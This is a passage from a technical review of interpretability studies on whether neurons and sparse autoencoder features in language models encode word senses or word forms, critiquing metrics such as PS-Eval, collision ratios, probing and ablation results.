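Ait Hou and Hwa applied the index to neurons in GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA. They concluded that a very small group of neurons encodes word sense, because only 0.5–0.9% of the neurons in each layer had an index above 2.

Some of those neurons may appear selective only by chance. Under the same assumptions as above, about 1.3% of neurons with no real difference between senses would have an index above 2 with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% would with ten. For the words with the fewest sentences, most of the apparently selective neurons could be noise.

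They also tested the form detectors, neurons they had picked out without sense labels because they fired consistently on one word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. With ten sentences per sense, only about 72% of neurons whose firing doesn't depend on sense would measure below 0.5, so 67.3% is close to the maximum one could expect. But noise would push many other neurons below 0.5 too, so we would need the same percentage for ordinary neurons to know whether form detectors are sense-blind more often.

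The 0.1% is more informative because 0.7–0.9% of all GPT-2 neurons are sense-selective, so form detectors seem to be selective less often. This is partly due to how Ait Hou and Hwa chose them. A neuron that fires on only one sense of "bank" doesn't fire consistently across all sentences with "bank", so it is unlikely to qualify as a form detector.

### Probing the neurons for sense

Ait Hou and Hwa also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons. They trained each probe on all the sentences but one, tested it on the remaining sentence, and repeated this for every sentence. Accuracy was 91.1% with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. The word itself could be identified from each group about 85% of the time.

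Ait Hou and Hwa don't describe a separate set of sentences for choosing the neurons. If they chose and tested neurons on the same sentences, the selection itself produces part of the gap between 91.1% and 41.9%. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, and gives the example of researchers who sort neurons into groups and then test them on the same data. Leaving a sentence out of the training doesn't help if that sentence was already used to choose the neurons. *Genetic variants and their interactions in disease risk prediction* describes the same error in genetics, where it leads to "grossly over-optimistic results".

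The effect can be large. Suppose none of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer distinguished the two senses. With ten sentences per sense, the measured indices of the 50 neurons that happened to separate them best would still be about 1.2 or more. A probe that combined these neurons would probably do very well on those sentences and no better than chance on new ones.

The 41.9% is also oddly low. Ait Hou and Hwa call it near chance, but it is well below the 50% that guessing would give with two equally common senses. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) give a likely reason in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. When a test leaves out one of ten financial sentences, the probe trains on nine financial sentences and ten river ones. A probe that finds nothing useful in the activations then leans slightly toward "river", which is the wrong answer. The reverse happens when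 the test leaves out a river sentence.

Austin and colleagues tested a similar classifier on random data, and its AUC averaged 0.23, when a fair AUC would be 0.5. The bias is worst for classifiers that stay close to the average of their training data, and Ait Hou and Hwa used a setting that normally keeps a classifier close to that average. Austin and colleagues remove the bias by also dropping one random training example from the opposite class.

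The 68.9% for random neurons is the most trustworthy of the three figures, because nobody selected those neurons for their sense differences. It suggests that information about sense is spread widely across neurons, even though few have an index above 2. A sense-blind label for one unit is therefore weak evidence about what the whole layer represents.

### Adding unrelated words and synonyms

A feature can fire equally on both senses of "bank" without having anything to do with the word. Feature #5132, the dense GPT-2 feature that fired on 47.5% of inputs, was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words (57%), including "foot", "church" and "kick". That is roughly what one would expect from a feature whose firing doesn't depend on the word. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that fires this often, across hundreds of unrelated words, isn't tracking the form of any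 of them.

Testing the feature on unrelated words helps show whether it responds to a particular word. If it fires on "bank" much more often than on random nouns in similar sentences, the word affects when it fires. If the rates are about the same, the sense test provides no evidence about word form.

The sense test also needs a reverse version that keeps the meaning and changes the word form. For the financial sense of "bank", the reverse version uses sentences about lenders and credit unions that never include the word. The table shows invented firing rates for four features that the two tests together would tell apart.

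| Feature | Financial "bank" | River "bank" | "Lender" and similar words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 95% | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| "Bank" in its financial sense | 90% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Finance in general | 90% | 3% | 85% | 1% |
| Dense feature | 48% | 47% | 49% | 47% |

The sense test alone can't separate the first row from the last, or the second from the third.

Finding synonyms can be difficult. Of the 407 words in Ait Hou and Hwa's data, 172 had a usable synonym for one sense, 160 had one for the other, and only 81 had one for both. Synonyms also rarely match exactly. If a finance feature doesn't fire on "credit union", it may be tied to the word "bank", or it may respond to a kind of institution that excludes credit unions. Using several synonyms makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

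Ma and colleagues tested features that seemed to track reasoning by varying wording and meaning separately. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning, and 45–90% of the features fired, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model found non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't.

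The same approach would work for "bank", but pasting the word into random text doesn't show which sense is meant, so a feature for financial banks might fire by default. Using a language model to search for failures can show that they exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, a researcher needs paraphrases written without knowledge of whether the feature fires on them.

### The same meaning in two scripts

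Paraphrases change the wording and may slightly change the meaning. Serbian allows a cleaner test, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts to test which SAE features in Gemma-3-27B persist when the form changes. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and accepted only 70.7% of the Serbian ones without correction.

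For each pair of texts, Karne measured the Jaccard overlap of the active features.

| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English paraphrases) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and Russian) | 0.13 |

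An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no words or alphabet, but their features overlapped three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. Spelling can't explain this, so many of the shared features must track something about the content. However, Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, usually a full stop, where a feature for the word "bank" would seldom be active. The result is good evidence that meaning-based features exist, but it doesn't show much about how many features follow individual words.

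Karne then selected features that had labels describing content and fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne counted a miss when a feature did not fire on the same sentence in another form.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
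| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as English paraphrases, but only about twice as often as Russian. Karne notes that these ratios are probably exaggerated, because features were included only if they fired on English and Russian. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids that problem. Features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53, though the difference at layer 16 was negligible.

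A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. It fired in three languages, so it isn't a word-form feature, but changing the alphabet stopped it. Karne suggests that features work worst on the forms a model has seen least, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare online. A more general feature might also have fired in its place.

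Features don't divide neatly into those that track form and those that track meaning. A few misses in the reverse test are normal even for a feature that tracks meaning, so it makes sense to report the miss rate and compare it with the rate for simple paraphrases. A word-form feature should miss nearly every synonym.

### Screening features with a language model

Few researchers will collect 70 sentences per sense for thousands of features. Meng and colleagues wrote a prompt that could serve as a low-effort first screen, although they used it to select training data. A language model reads up to 12 of a feature's top examples, with the peak token marked in each, and rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the word's sense or role is across the marked tokens. The prompt includes warnings that similar sentence topics are not evidence of consistency and that later text can't have caused the activation.

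If every marked token is "bank" and the score is low, the examples probably mix senses, and the feature is a good candidate for the full test. A high score is less useful, because a rare sense can easily be missing from only 12 examples. Adding random sentences that contain the word, including some on which the feature doesn't fire, would make a high score more convincing.

A feature can also score low for reasons unrelated to word senses. When Meng and colleagues read the top examples of 200 random features from one Gemma SAE, they found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. They checked 50 of the features that passed their filter and found them generally coherent, but they didn't compare the judge's scores with sentences labeled by sense. For now, the screen is best used to decide which features to test first.

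### Reading the two checks together

The table combines the sense test with the check for a shared word form. It applies only when there are enough sentences to show a clear difference between senses or to rule out a meaningful one. Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

| | Fires about equally on both senses | Fires much more on one sense |
|---|---|---|
| **One word form dominates every activation range** | Word-form feature, if it rarely fires on unrelated words | Feature for one sense of that word, likely to miss synonyms |
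| **Peaks fall on many word forms** | Dense feature, a mixture of concepts, or a feature for something unrelated to sense, such as grammar | Likely a feature for a broader concept, if it also fires on synonyms |

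## What sense tests find across whole dictionaries

Testing one feature on one word can take 140 labeled sentences, and a dictionary has thousands of features. Two studies, one by Minegishi and colleagues and one by Ait Hou and Hwa, summarized whole dictionaries with tests that take less work. Their results seem to conflict, because larger dictionaries separated senses better in one study but not in the other.

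The hope that a sparse dictionary would separate senses is older than this work. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied an earlier kind of word vector that stays the same in every context. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, with more weight on the common ones. They then expressed each word's vector as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 shared directions. For "tie", the words nearest to its directions were about clothing, sports results, electrical wiring and, by mistake, opera singing. When the method picked a word's senses from a list of 20, it found 75% of the correct ones and 65% of its picks were right, which was about as good as non-native English speakers did.

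An SAE has a different task because the activation vector at "bank" comes from a single sentence, where the word usually has only one sense. The dictionary can represent that vector with a feature for the sense, a feature for the word, or both.

### How PS-Eval works

PS-Eval consists of 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context. In half of them, the shared word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings. Every shared word is a single GPT-2 token.

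*Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, a set of slides by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, shows that each prompt in the benchmark is a sentence followed by a phrase such as "The space means". The whole sentence comes before the second "space", so a GPT-style model can use all of it to identify the meaning. But the model may represent a word differently in a phrase about definitions than in ordinary text.

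The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation vector at the target word.
2. Encode both vectors with the SAE.
3. Find the most active feature for each.
4. Check whether it is the same feature, and place the pair in the table below.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different top features | False negative | True negative |

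Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning. Because the two groups are equally large, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

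### The score of a dictionary that ignores meaning

If a dictionary has one feature per word form, and that feature is always the strongest on its word, both sentences in every pair have the same top feature. Recall is then 1, specificity is 0, and precision and accuracy are both 0.5. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which looks respectable even though the dictionary never separates two senses. A dictionary in which one dense feature is strongest on every word would get the same scores.

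Minegishi and colleagues also calculated the scores for the opposite case, an SAE that activates features at random. Only accuracy is the same for both useless dictionaries, at 0.5. The random SAE's F1 is almost 0 and its specificity is almost 1. They therefore warn against relying on specificity alone and recommend accuracy or F1 as safer.

This affects their comparison of activation functions, in which they rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last by F1. They report recall and F1 for each SAE, and with equal groups these determine the accuracy:

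$$\text{accuracy} = 1 + \text{recall} - \frac{\text{recall}}{F_1}$$

The table applies this formula to their results for layer 4 of GPT-2 small.

| Dictionary | Recall | F1 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.903 | 0.762 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.659 | 0.49 |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.67 |
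| TopK, *k* = 96 | 0.881 | 0.649 | 0.52 |
| TopK, *k* = 192 | 0.754 | 0.617 | 0.53 |
| One feature per word form (calculated) | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

The first JumpReLU SAE is practically indistinguishable from the word-form dictionary. It has a higher F1 than TopK only because F1 is higher when the top feature stays the same, regardless of meaning. The TopK SAE with *k* = 384 has a lower F1 than the word-form dictionary, yet it separates senses much better than either JumpReLU SAE.

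ReLU ranks first by either measure, but the order of the other two isn't well supported. At layer 6, the implied accuracy of the TopK SAE with *k* = 384 drops to about 0.52, so its advantage may be specific to layer 4. The implied figures are approximate. For ReLU at this width and layer, Minegishi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.66 elsewhere, well below the 0.72 that its recall and F1 imply.

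The SAEs also differed in sparsity. On average, 531 features were active in the ReLU SAE, and 729 and 831 in the two JumpReLU SAEs. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so one JumpReLU SAE had more active features than the vector has dimensions. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on a far larger model had fewer than 300 active features. These results are therefore weak evidence about JumpReLU SAEs as researchers normally train them.

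### Width, training text and depth

Minegishi and colleagues also varied the number of features in their ReLU SAEs.

| Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.601 | 0.498 |
| 12,288 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 24,576 | 0.659 | 0.637 |
| 49,152 | 0.667 | 0.655 |
| 98,304 | 0.658 | 0.669 |

Accuracy rose with dictionary size up to about 49,000 features, then mostly leveled off. With 1,112 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so the differences among the three largest dictionaries could be noise. At layer 6, the smallest dictionary did no better than one that ignores meaning.

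By default, these SAEs were trained on sentences from Word-in-Context, which also supplies the test. Training ran for 200,000 steps with 8,192 items per batch, so each SAE must have been trained on the same short sentences many times. Training on general web text instead, as most researchers do, raised recall and lowered precision at all three widths compared. The top feature changed less often, and an unchanged top feature was weaker evidence of the same meaning. Both changes make the scores more like those of a word-form dictionary.

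Specificity rose with depth from about layer 6. This fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that sharing a word contributes less to activation overlap in later layers. However, the reconstruction error and the number of active features also rose. If the top feature becomes more erratic with depth, specificity will rise even though the dictionary is no better at separating senses.

The same problem affects their comparison of model components at layer 4. SAEs trained on attention outputs had much higher specificity than those trained on the residual stream or the MLP, but lower F1. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that attention helps distinguish a word's meanings, which is plausible because attention brings in the context. But the lower F1 suggests the top feature also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same, so these SAEs may be responding to any change in context.

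### Public SAEs and the strongest feature

Minegishi and colleagues ran PS-Eval on three SAEs that other researchers had released.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

In the GPT-2 SAE, the top feature changed in only 38% of the different-meaning pairs, so it usually didn't separate the senses. The Gemma result is worse, because the top feature changed in 30% of the different-meaning pairs and 26% of the same-meaning pairs, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

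Gemma's features may still separate senses, because PS-Eval compares only the strongest feature in each sentence. Suppose a word-form feature for "bank" fires at strength 10 in both sentences, a finance feature fires at 6 in one, and a river feature fires at 6 in the other. The dictionary separates the senses, but PS-Eval counts the pair as a failure. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead. The Gemma SAE also came from layer 20, near the end of the model, where the strongest feature may have more to do with predicting the next word.

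The logit lens was applied to a few examples to check that top features track meanings. The results for "space" supported this. The top feature in a sentence about astronauts promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the one in a sentence about a gap between teeth promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

The "ball" example from Minegishi and colleagues is less convincing. In a sentence about a formal dance, the top feature promoted "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". They associate "park" with social gatherings, but these tokens seem to complete words that start with "ball", such as "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". In the other sentence, about a ball rolling into a pocket, the top feature promoted "handler" and "player". PS-Eval counts the pair as a success because the two features differ, even though one of them apparently tracks spelling.

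### What the collision ratio counts

Ait Hou and Hwa examined all the features active on a word rather than only the strongest one. They used SAEs for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, and the same 407 words as in their study of neurons. They counted a feature as active on a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They counted an active feature as sense-blind if it fired for both senses with a Cohen's *d* below 0.5 between them. The collision ratio is the share of active features that are sense-blind.

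| Layer | Active features per word (32k) | Sense-blind features per word (32k) | Collision ratio (32k) | Collision ratio (128k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In SAEs for Pythia-410M with about 65,000 features each, the ratio was 19–36%.

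The ratios don't quite match the other columns. At layer 11, for example, 3.9 divided by 18.4 is 21%, not 28.9%. Ait Hou and Hwa probably calculated a ratio for each word and then averaged the ratios, which gives words with few active features as much weight as words with many. Dividing the averages instead gives 15–31% for the smaller SAE.

Ait Hou and Hwa report in their abstract that 18–36% of features blend senses. This is a share of the features active on a polysemous word, not of the whole dictionary. At layer 8, an average of 2.7 sense-blind features per word gives about 1,100 cases across the 407 words. Even if each case involved a different feature, they would make up only about 3% of the smaller dictionary. The true share is lower because the same feature can be sense-blind for many words.

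### Feature #5132

About a fifth of those 1,100 cases come from one feature, #5132, the dense feature in the 32k SAE at layer 8. It fired on 47.5% of inputs and was sense-blind for 232 words.

A dense feature easily qualifies under the rules for counting features. Suppose a feature fires at random on 47.5% of inputs, and each sense has ten sentences. It will fire on more than three of the ten for at least one sense about 95% of the time, so it will count as active on nearly every word. Because its firing doesn't depend on the sense, it will often count as sense-blind too. A feature for the word "bank" can add at most one case to the total.

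Five features like #5132 would therefore be enough to produce the whole collision ratio at layer 8, without any word-form features. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report how the cases are distributed across features, so we can't tell how close this is to the truth. A histogram of how many words each feature is sense-blind for would largely settle the question. Features that are sense-blind for only one word would be the best candidates for word-form features.

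Neuronpedia labels feature #5132 "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa reasonably object that the label is too narrow to explain a feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs.

### What dense features do

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these dense features are a by-product of SAE training, they trained a new SAE on the model's activations after removing the directions spanned by the dense features. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. This suggests that the model itself has some directions active on a large share of tokens.

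Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which fire when the activation lies on opposite sides of a line. Sun and colleagues found this in GPT-2 as well. Feature #5132 fires on nearly half of inputs, so it could easily belong to such a pair. Searching the SAE for a feature with the opposite encoder and decoder directions would be a quick check.

They identified several jobs that dense features do:

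- Some track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.
- Some fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group, mainly in early layers.
- Some promote words that start with a particular letter, and are dense only in the last layer.
- Some affect how certain the model's next prediction is.
- Some seem to track whichever idea is current in a passage, so their meaning changes from one text to another.

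A feature from most of these groups could easily be sense-blind for "bank" without tracking the word. All of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are nouns or verbs, so a feature for nouns and verbs in general might be sense-blind for nearly all of them. Some non-dense features, such as one for plural nouns or the style of 1960s newspapers, would cause the same problem.

The collision ratio is highest at layer 0, falls until layer 8 and then rises again in the smaller SAE. Sun and colleagues found brief increases in moderately dense features in Gemma's early layers, mostly tied to parts of speech, and a clearer increase in its last two layers. The similarity is only suggestive because the models and SAEs differ. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and think some may be noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

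The collision ratio therefore combines word-form features with grammatical features, dense features and anything else that doesn't depend on sense. It gives at most an upper limit on the share of active features that are word-form features. Even this limit is only approximate, because with about ten sentences per sense, many sense-blind features will score above 0.5 by chance and drop out of the count. Ait Hou and Hwa's claim that 18–36% of the features active on polysemous words represent a word form is unsupported. Excluding any feature that also fires on unrelated words would bring the estimate closer to the real figure.

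### Why the two studies disagree about width

Most of the disagreement disappears when we compare similar dictionary sizes. Ait Hou and Hwa increased the dictionary fourfold, from 32,000 to 128,000 features. The closest comparison in PS-Eval is also a fourfold increase, from 24,576 to 98,304 features. Over that range, accuracy stayed at 0.66 at layer 4 and rose from 0.64 to 0.67 at layer 6. PS-Eval's clearest gains came at smaller dictionary sizes, which Ait Hou and Hwa didn't test.

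The two measures can also respond differently to a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries often split a single-token feature into several features for different contexts. If a larger dictionary adds a strong feature for financial banks, the top feature may change and PS-Eval accuracy may improve. The collision ratio also includes weaker features, and the dense ones will probably remain at any width if they come from the model's own activations.

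Splitting should still lower the collision ratio somewhat, because each word-form feature that splits by sense removes a sense-blind feature. At layer 8, the number of sense-blind features per word fell only from 2.7 to 2.6. Either few word-form features split by sense over this range, or there were few to begin with.

### Measuring separation without word senses

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with the model's original units, using each unit's full range of activations. For each unit and each of $k$ concepts, they estimated the distribution of activations $f_i$. They then measured how far apart the distributions were with a normalized Jensen–Shannon distance:

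$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{f}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$H$ is entropy and $\bar{f}$ is the average of the distributions. $D$ is 0 if the unit responds to all the concepts in the same way and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the average over units in Gemma-2-2B for three of the five datasets.

| Units | Parts of speech | Named entities | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
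| Original model | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 |
| SAE with 16k features | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.650 |
| SAE with 65k features | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.709 |

SAE features separated the concepts better on all five datasets, and the larger SAE did best. But none of the concepts are word senses. A feature that fires on every "bank" would fire mostly in business news, so it could get a high score for news topics without separating the two meanings of "bank".

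Rare features probably inflate the scores as well. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit a score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept. A feature that fires only once in the dataset therefore always scores 1, and one that fires twice at random would score 1 a quarter of the time if there were four equally common concepts. Larger dictionaries tend to have more rare features, so this rule may explain some of the apparent gain from width.

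Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score that requires no concept labels. A feature scores higher when the inputs that activate it also activate many of the same other features. A "bank" feature that fires on both loans and rivers would probably score low, so the score might help find sense-blind features without sense labels. However, they tested it only on image and image-text models.

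### Splitting features for "too" and "cookies"

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, changed the training method to discourage features that blend several things. A small second SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a limited set of shared parts. The main SAE then incurs a penalty for each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ that the second SAE can rebuild easily:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

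Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the rebuilt direction and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. If a feature for "too" is a blend of directions that other features also use, the penalty pushes the SAE to represent it differently.

In GPT-2 large, an ordinary SAE used the same feature for "too" whether it meant "excessively" or "also". The SAE with the penalty had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". It also divided "let" into three features, for suggestions ("let's go"), changes of subject ("let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with the penalty separated edible cookies from browser cookies, although Levinson notes that the Gemma SAEs weren't fully trained.

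Levinson chose these examples from features that looked likely to have split, so they don't show how often splitting happens. The published correlations show that some of the splits are incomplete. The ordinary "too" feature has a correlation of 0.71 with the "excessively" feature and 0.80 with the "also" feature. This is possible only if the two new features have a correlation of at least 0.14 with each other, so they must sometimes fire on the same tokens. The food feature and the closest web feature for "cookies" must have a correlation of at least 0.32.

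The label scores for "too" show how standard evaluation can favor a word-form feature. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original feature's label scored 0.73, while the labels for the two new features scored 0.68 and 0.17. Going by these scores, a researcher would prefer the feature that combines both meanings. Across the whole dictionary, however, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Reconstruction was somewhat less accurate, raising the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

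### Predicting senses from a few features

The best evidence that small groups of features can separate senses comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They trained an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix, one per vocabulary token, rather than on activations. The SAE describes the row for "bug" as the same combination of features in every sentence, but each feature's contribution to the score for "bug" depends on how well the model's final activation vector lines up with that feature's direction. In Qwen3.5-2B, features related to insects contributed more in a sentence about insects, and features related to software did so in one about programming.

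They tested this on CoarseWSD-20. For each sense, they used training sentences to select the eight features whose contributions differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned each test sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most in total. Because they selected the features without using the test sentences, the results don't have the circularity that probably affected Ait Hou and Hwa's probes.

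| Information used | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| Eight features chosen with shuffled sense labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Full activation vector | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, averaged over 20 words for the Qwen models and 13 for the Llama model. Eight features per sense retained most of the information in the full vector, so the SAE made much of the vector's information about sense readable from a few named directions. The full vector did slightly better than all the features together, so the SAE didn't add any information about sense.

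The result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs trained on activations. The features in this result also vary in how much they contribute, so a software feature can contribute a little when "bug" means an insect, and identifying the sense reliably takes a group of eight. But the same procedure would work on an ordinary SAE, using feature activations instead of contributions. It would count weaker features that PS-Eval ignores and would seldom select dense features, which rarely differ much between senses.

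## What happens when word-bound units are removed or edited

Knowing when a unit fires doesn't show how much it affects the model's output. A neuron could fire on every "bank" and have almost no effect. To test this, researchers change the unit and measure how the output changes. They have used different methods for neurons and SAE features, so a result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Removing neurons for one sense

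For each of 53 words with two senses, Ait Hou and Hwa compared the effects of removing groups of about 142 neurons. They removed neurons by mean-ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average, and recorded how the model's perplexity changed on sentences using each sense. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text worse.

A specificity score summarizes the two changes. It is low when an ablation affects both senses about equally and higher when it affects one sense more.

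| Neurons removed | Specificity |
|---|---|
| Selective for one sense | 0.66 |
| Selective for the other sense | 2.52 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. This matches the average of 0.66 and 2.52, divided by 0.24. But the ratio is more than ten for one sense and less than three for the other.

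Random neurons are a more useful comparison, and sense-blind neurons scored only slightly lower than they did. The 6.6-fold gap therefore mainly shows that sense-selective neurons are unusually specific. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that word-form overlap causes collateral damage, but these scores don't show that removing sense-blind neurons causes more damage than removing random ones.

They also tested ten words individually at layer 6, where removing sense-selective neurons was 5 to 72 times as specific. These ratios are large partly because their denominators are small. For "bank", removing the neurons selective for the financial sense raised perplexity on financial sentences and left it unchanged on river sentences. Removing sense-blind neurons had a negligible effect on both.

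Ait Hou and Hwa's test on held-out sentences is more convincing. GPT-2 gave higher probability to words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank or "shore" for a riverbank, 73% of the time. Removing sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. If guessing would score 50%, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing without the sense-selective neurons. This fits the earlier evidence that information about sense is spread across many neurons.

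Perplexity always changed by less than three points, and the changes were smaller in larger models. Ait Hou and Hwa expected small effects because they removed only about 150 of 3,000 to 20,000 neurons.

### Why the replacement value matters

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with an average are different doses of the same intervention. They measure the dose on a scale where +1 is the unit's normal activation, −1 is its activation in a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

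The same scale works for word senses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on financial banks and 2 on river banks. Mean-ablation replaces it with 4, the average of the two, which gives a dose of 0 and removes the difference between the senses. Zero-ablation gives a dose of −2 on financial sentences, which goes well past the value for river banks, and +2 on river sentences, which exaggerates the river signal instead of removing it. The two methods can therefore give quite different results for the same neuron.

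When a sense-blind neuron's activation is replaced with its average, the effect depends on which sentences are averaged. If a neuron always fires at 6 on "bank", replacing that activation with its average on "bank" changes nothing. Replacing it with the average over ordinary text, which might be close to zero, would remove the signal for the word. A negligible effect could therefore mean that the model doesn't need the neuron, or that the ablation hardly changed its activation.

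The change in output can also understate what a removed unit contributed, because later parts of the model can offset the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was knocked out, another increased its effect to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, in which some later units already oppose the removed signal and their opposition weakens as the signal does. Of the 81 later directions they tested in four models, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly to the dose.

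### Editing a fact about an ambiguous word

A researcher can also edit the weights that neurons feed into, instead of removing the neurons. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one stored fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a lookup table. The key $\mathbf{k}_*$ is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over texts with different short openings. The value $\mathbf{v}_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes $W$ so that $\mathbf{k}_*$ produces $\mathbf{v}_*$, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

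The edit also changes the output for any other key $\mathbf{k}$, by

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,\mathbf{k} = (\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\;\frac{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top} C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top} C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix, and $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. The fraction is 1 for the edited key and should be near 0 for unrelated subjects. It will be high for "bank" in the wrong sense if the two senses activate mostly the same neurons.

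Suppose, ignoring $C$, that sense-blind neurons supply 80% of the squared length of the financial key. If the river key matches it on those neurons and shares nothing else, the fraction is 0.8, so most of an edit about financial banks also applies to river banks. If the edit used only sense-selective neurons, the fraction would be zero.

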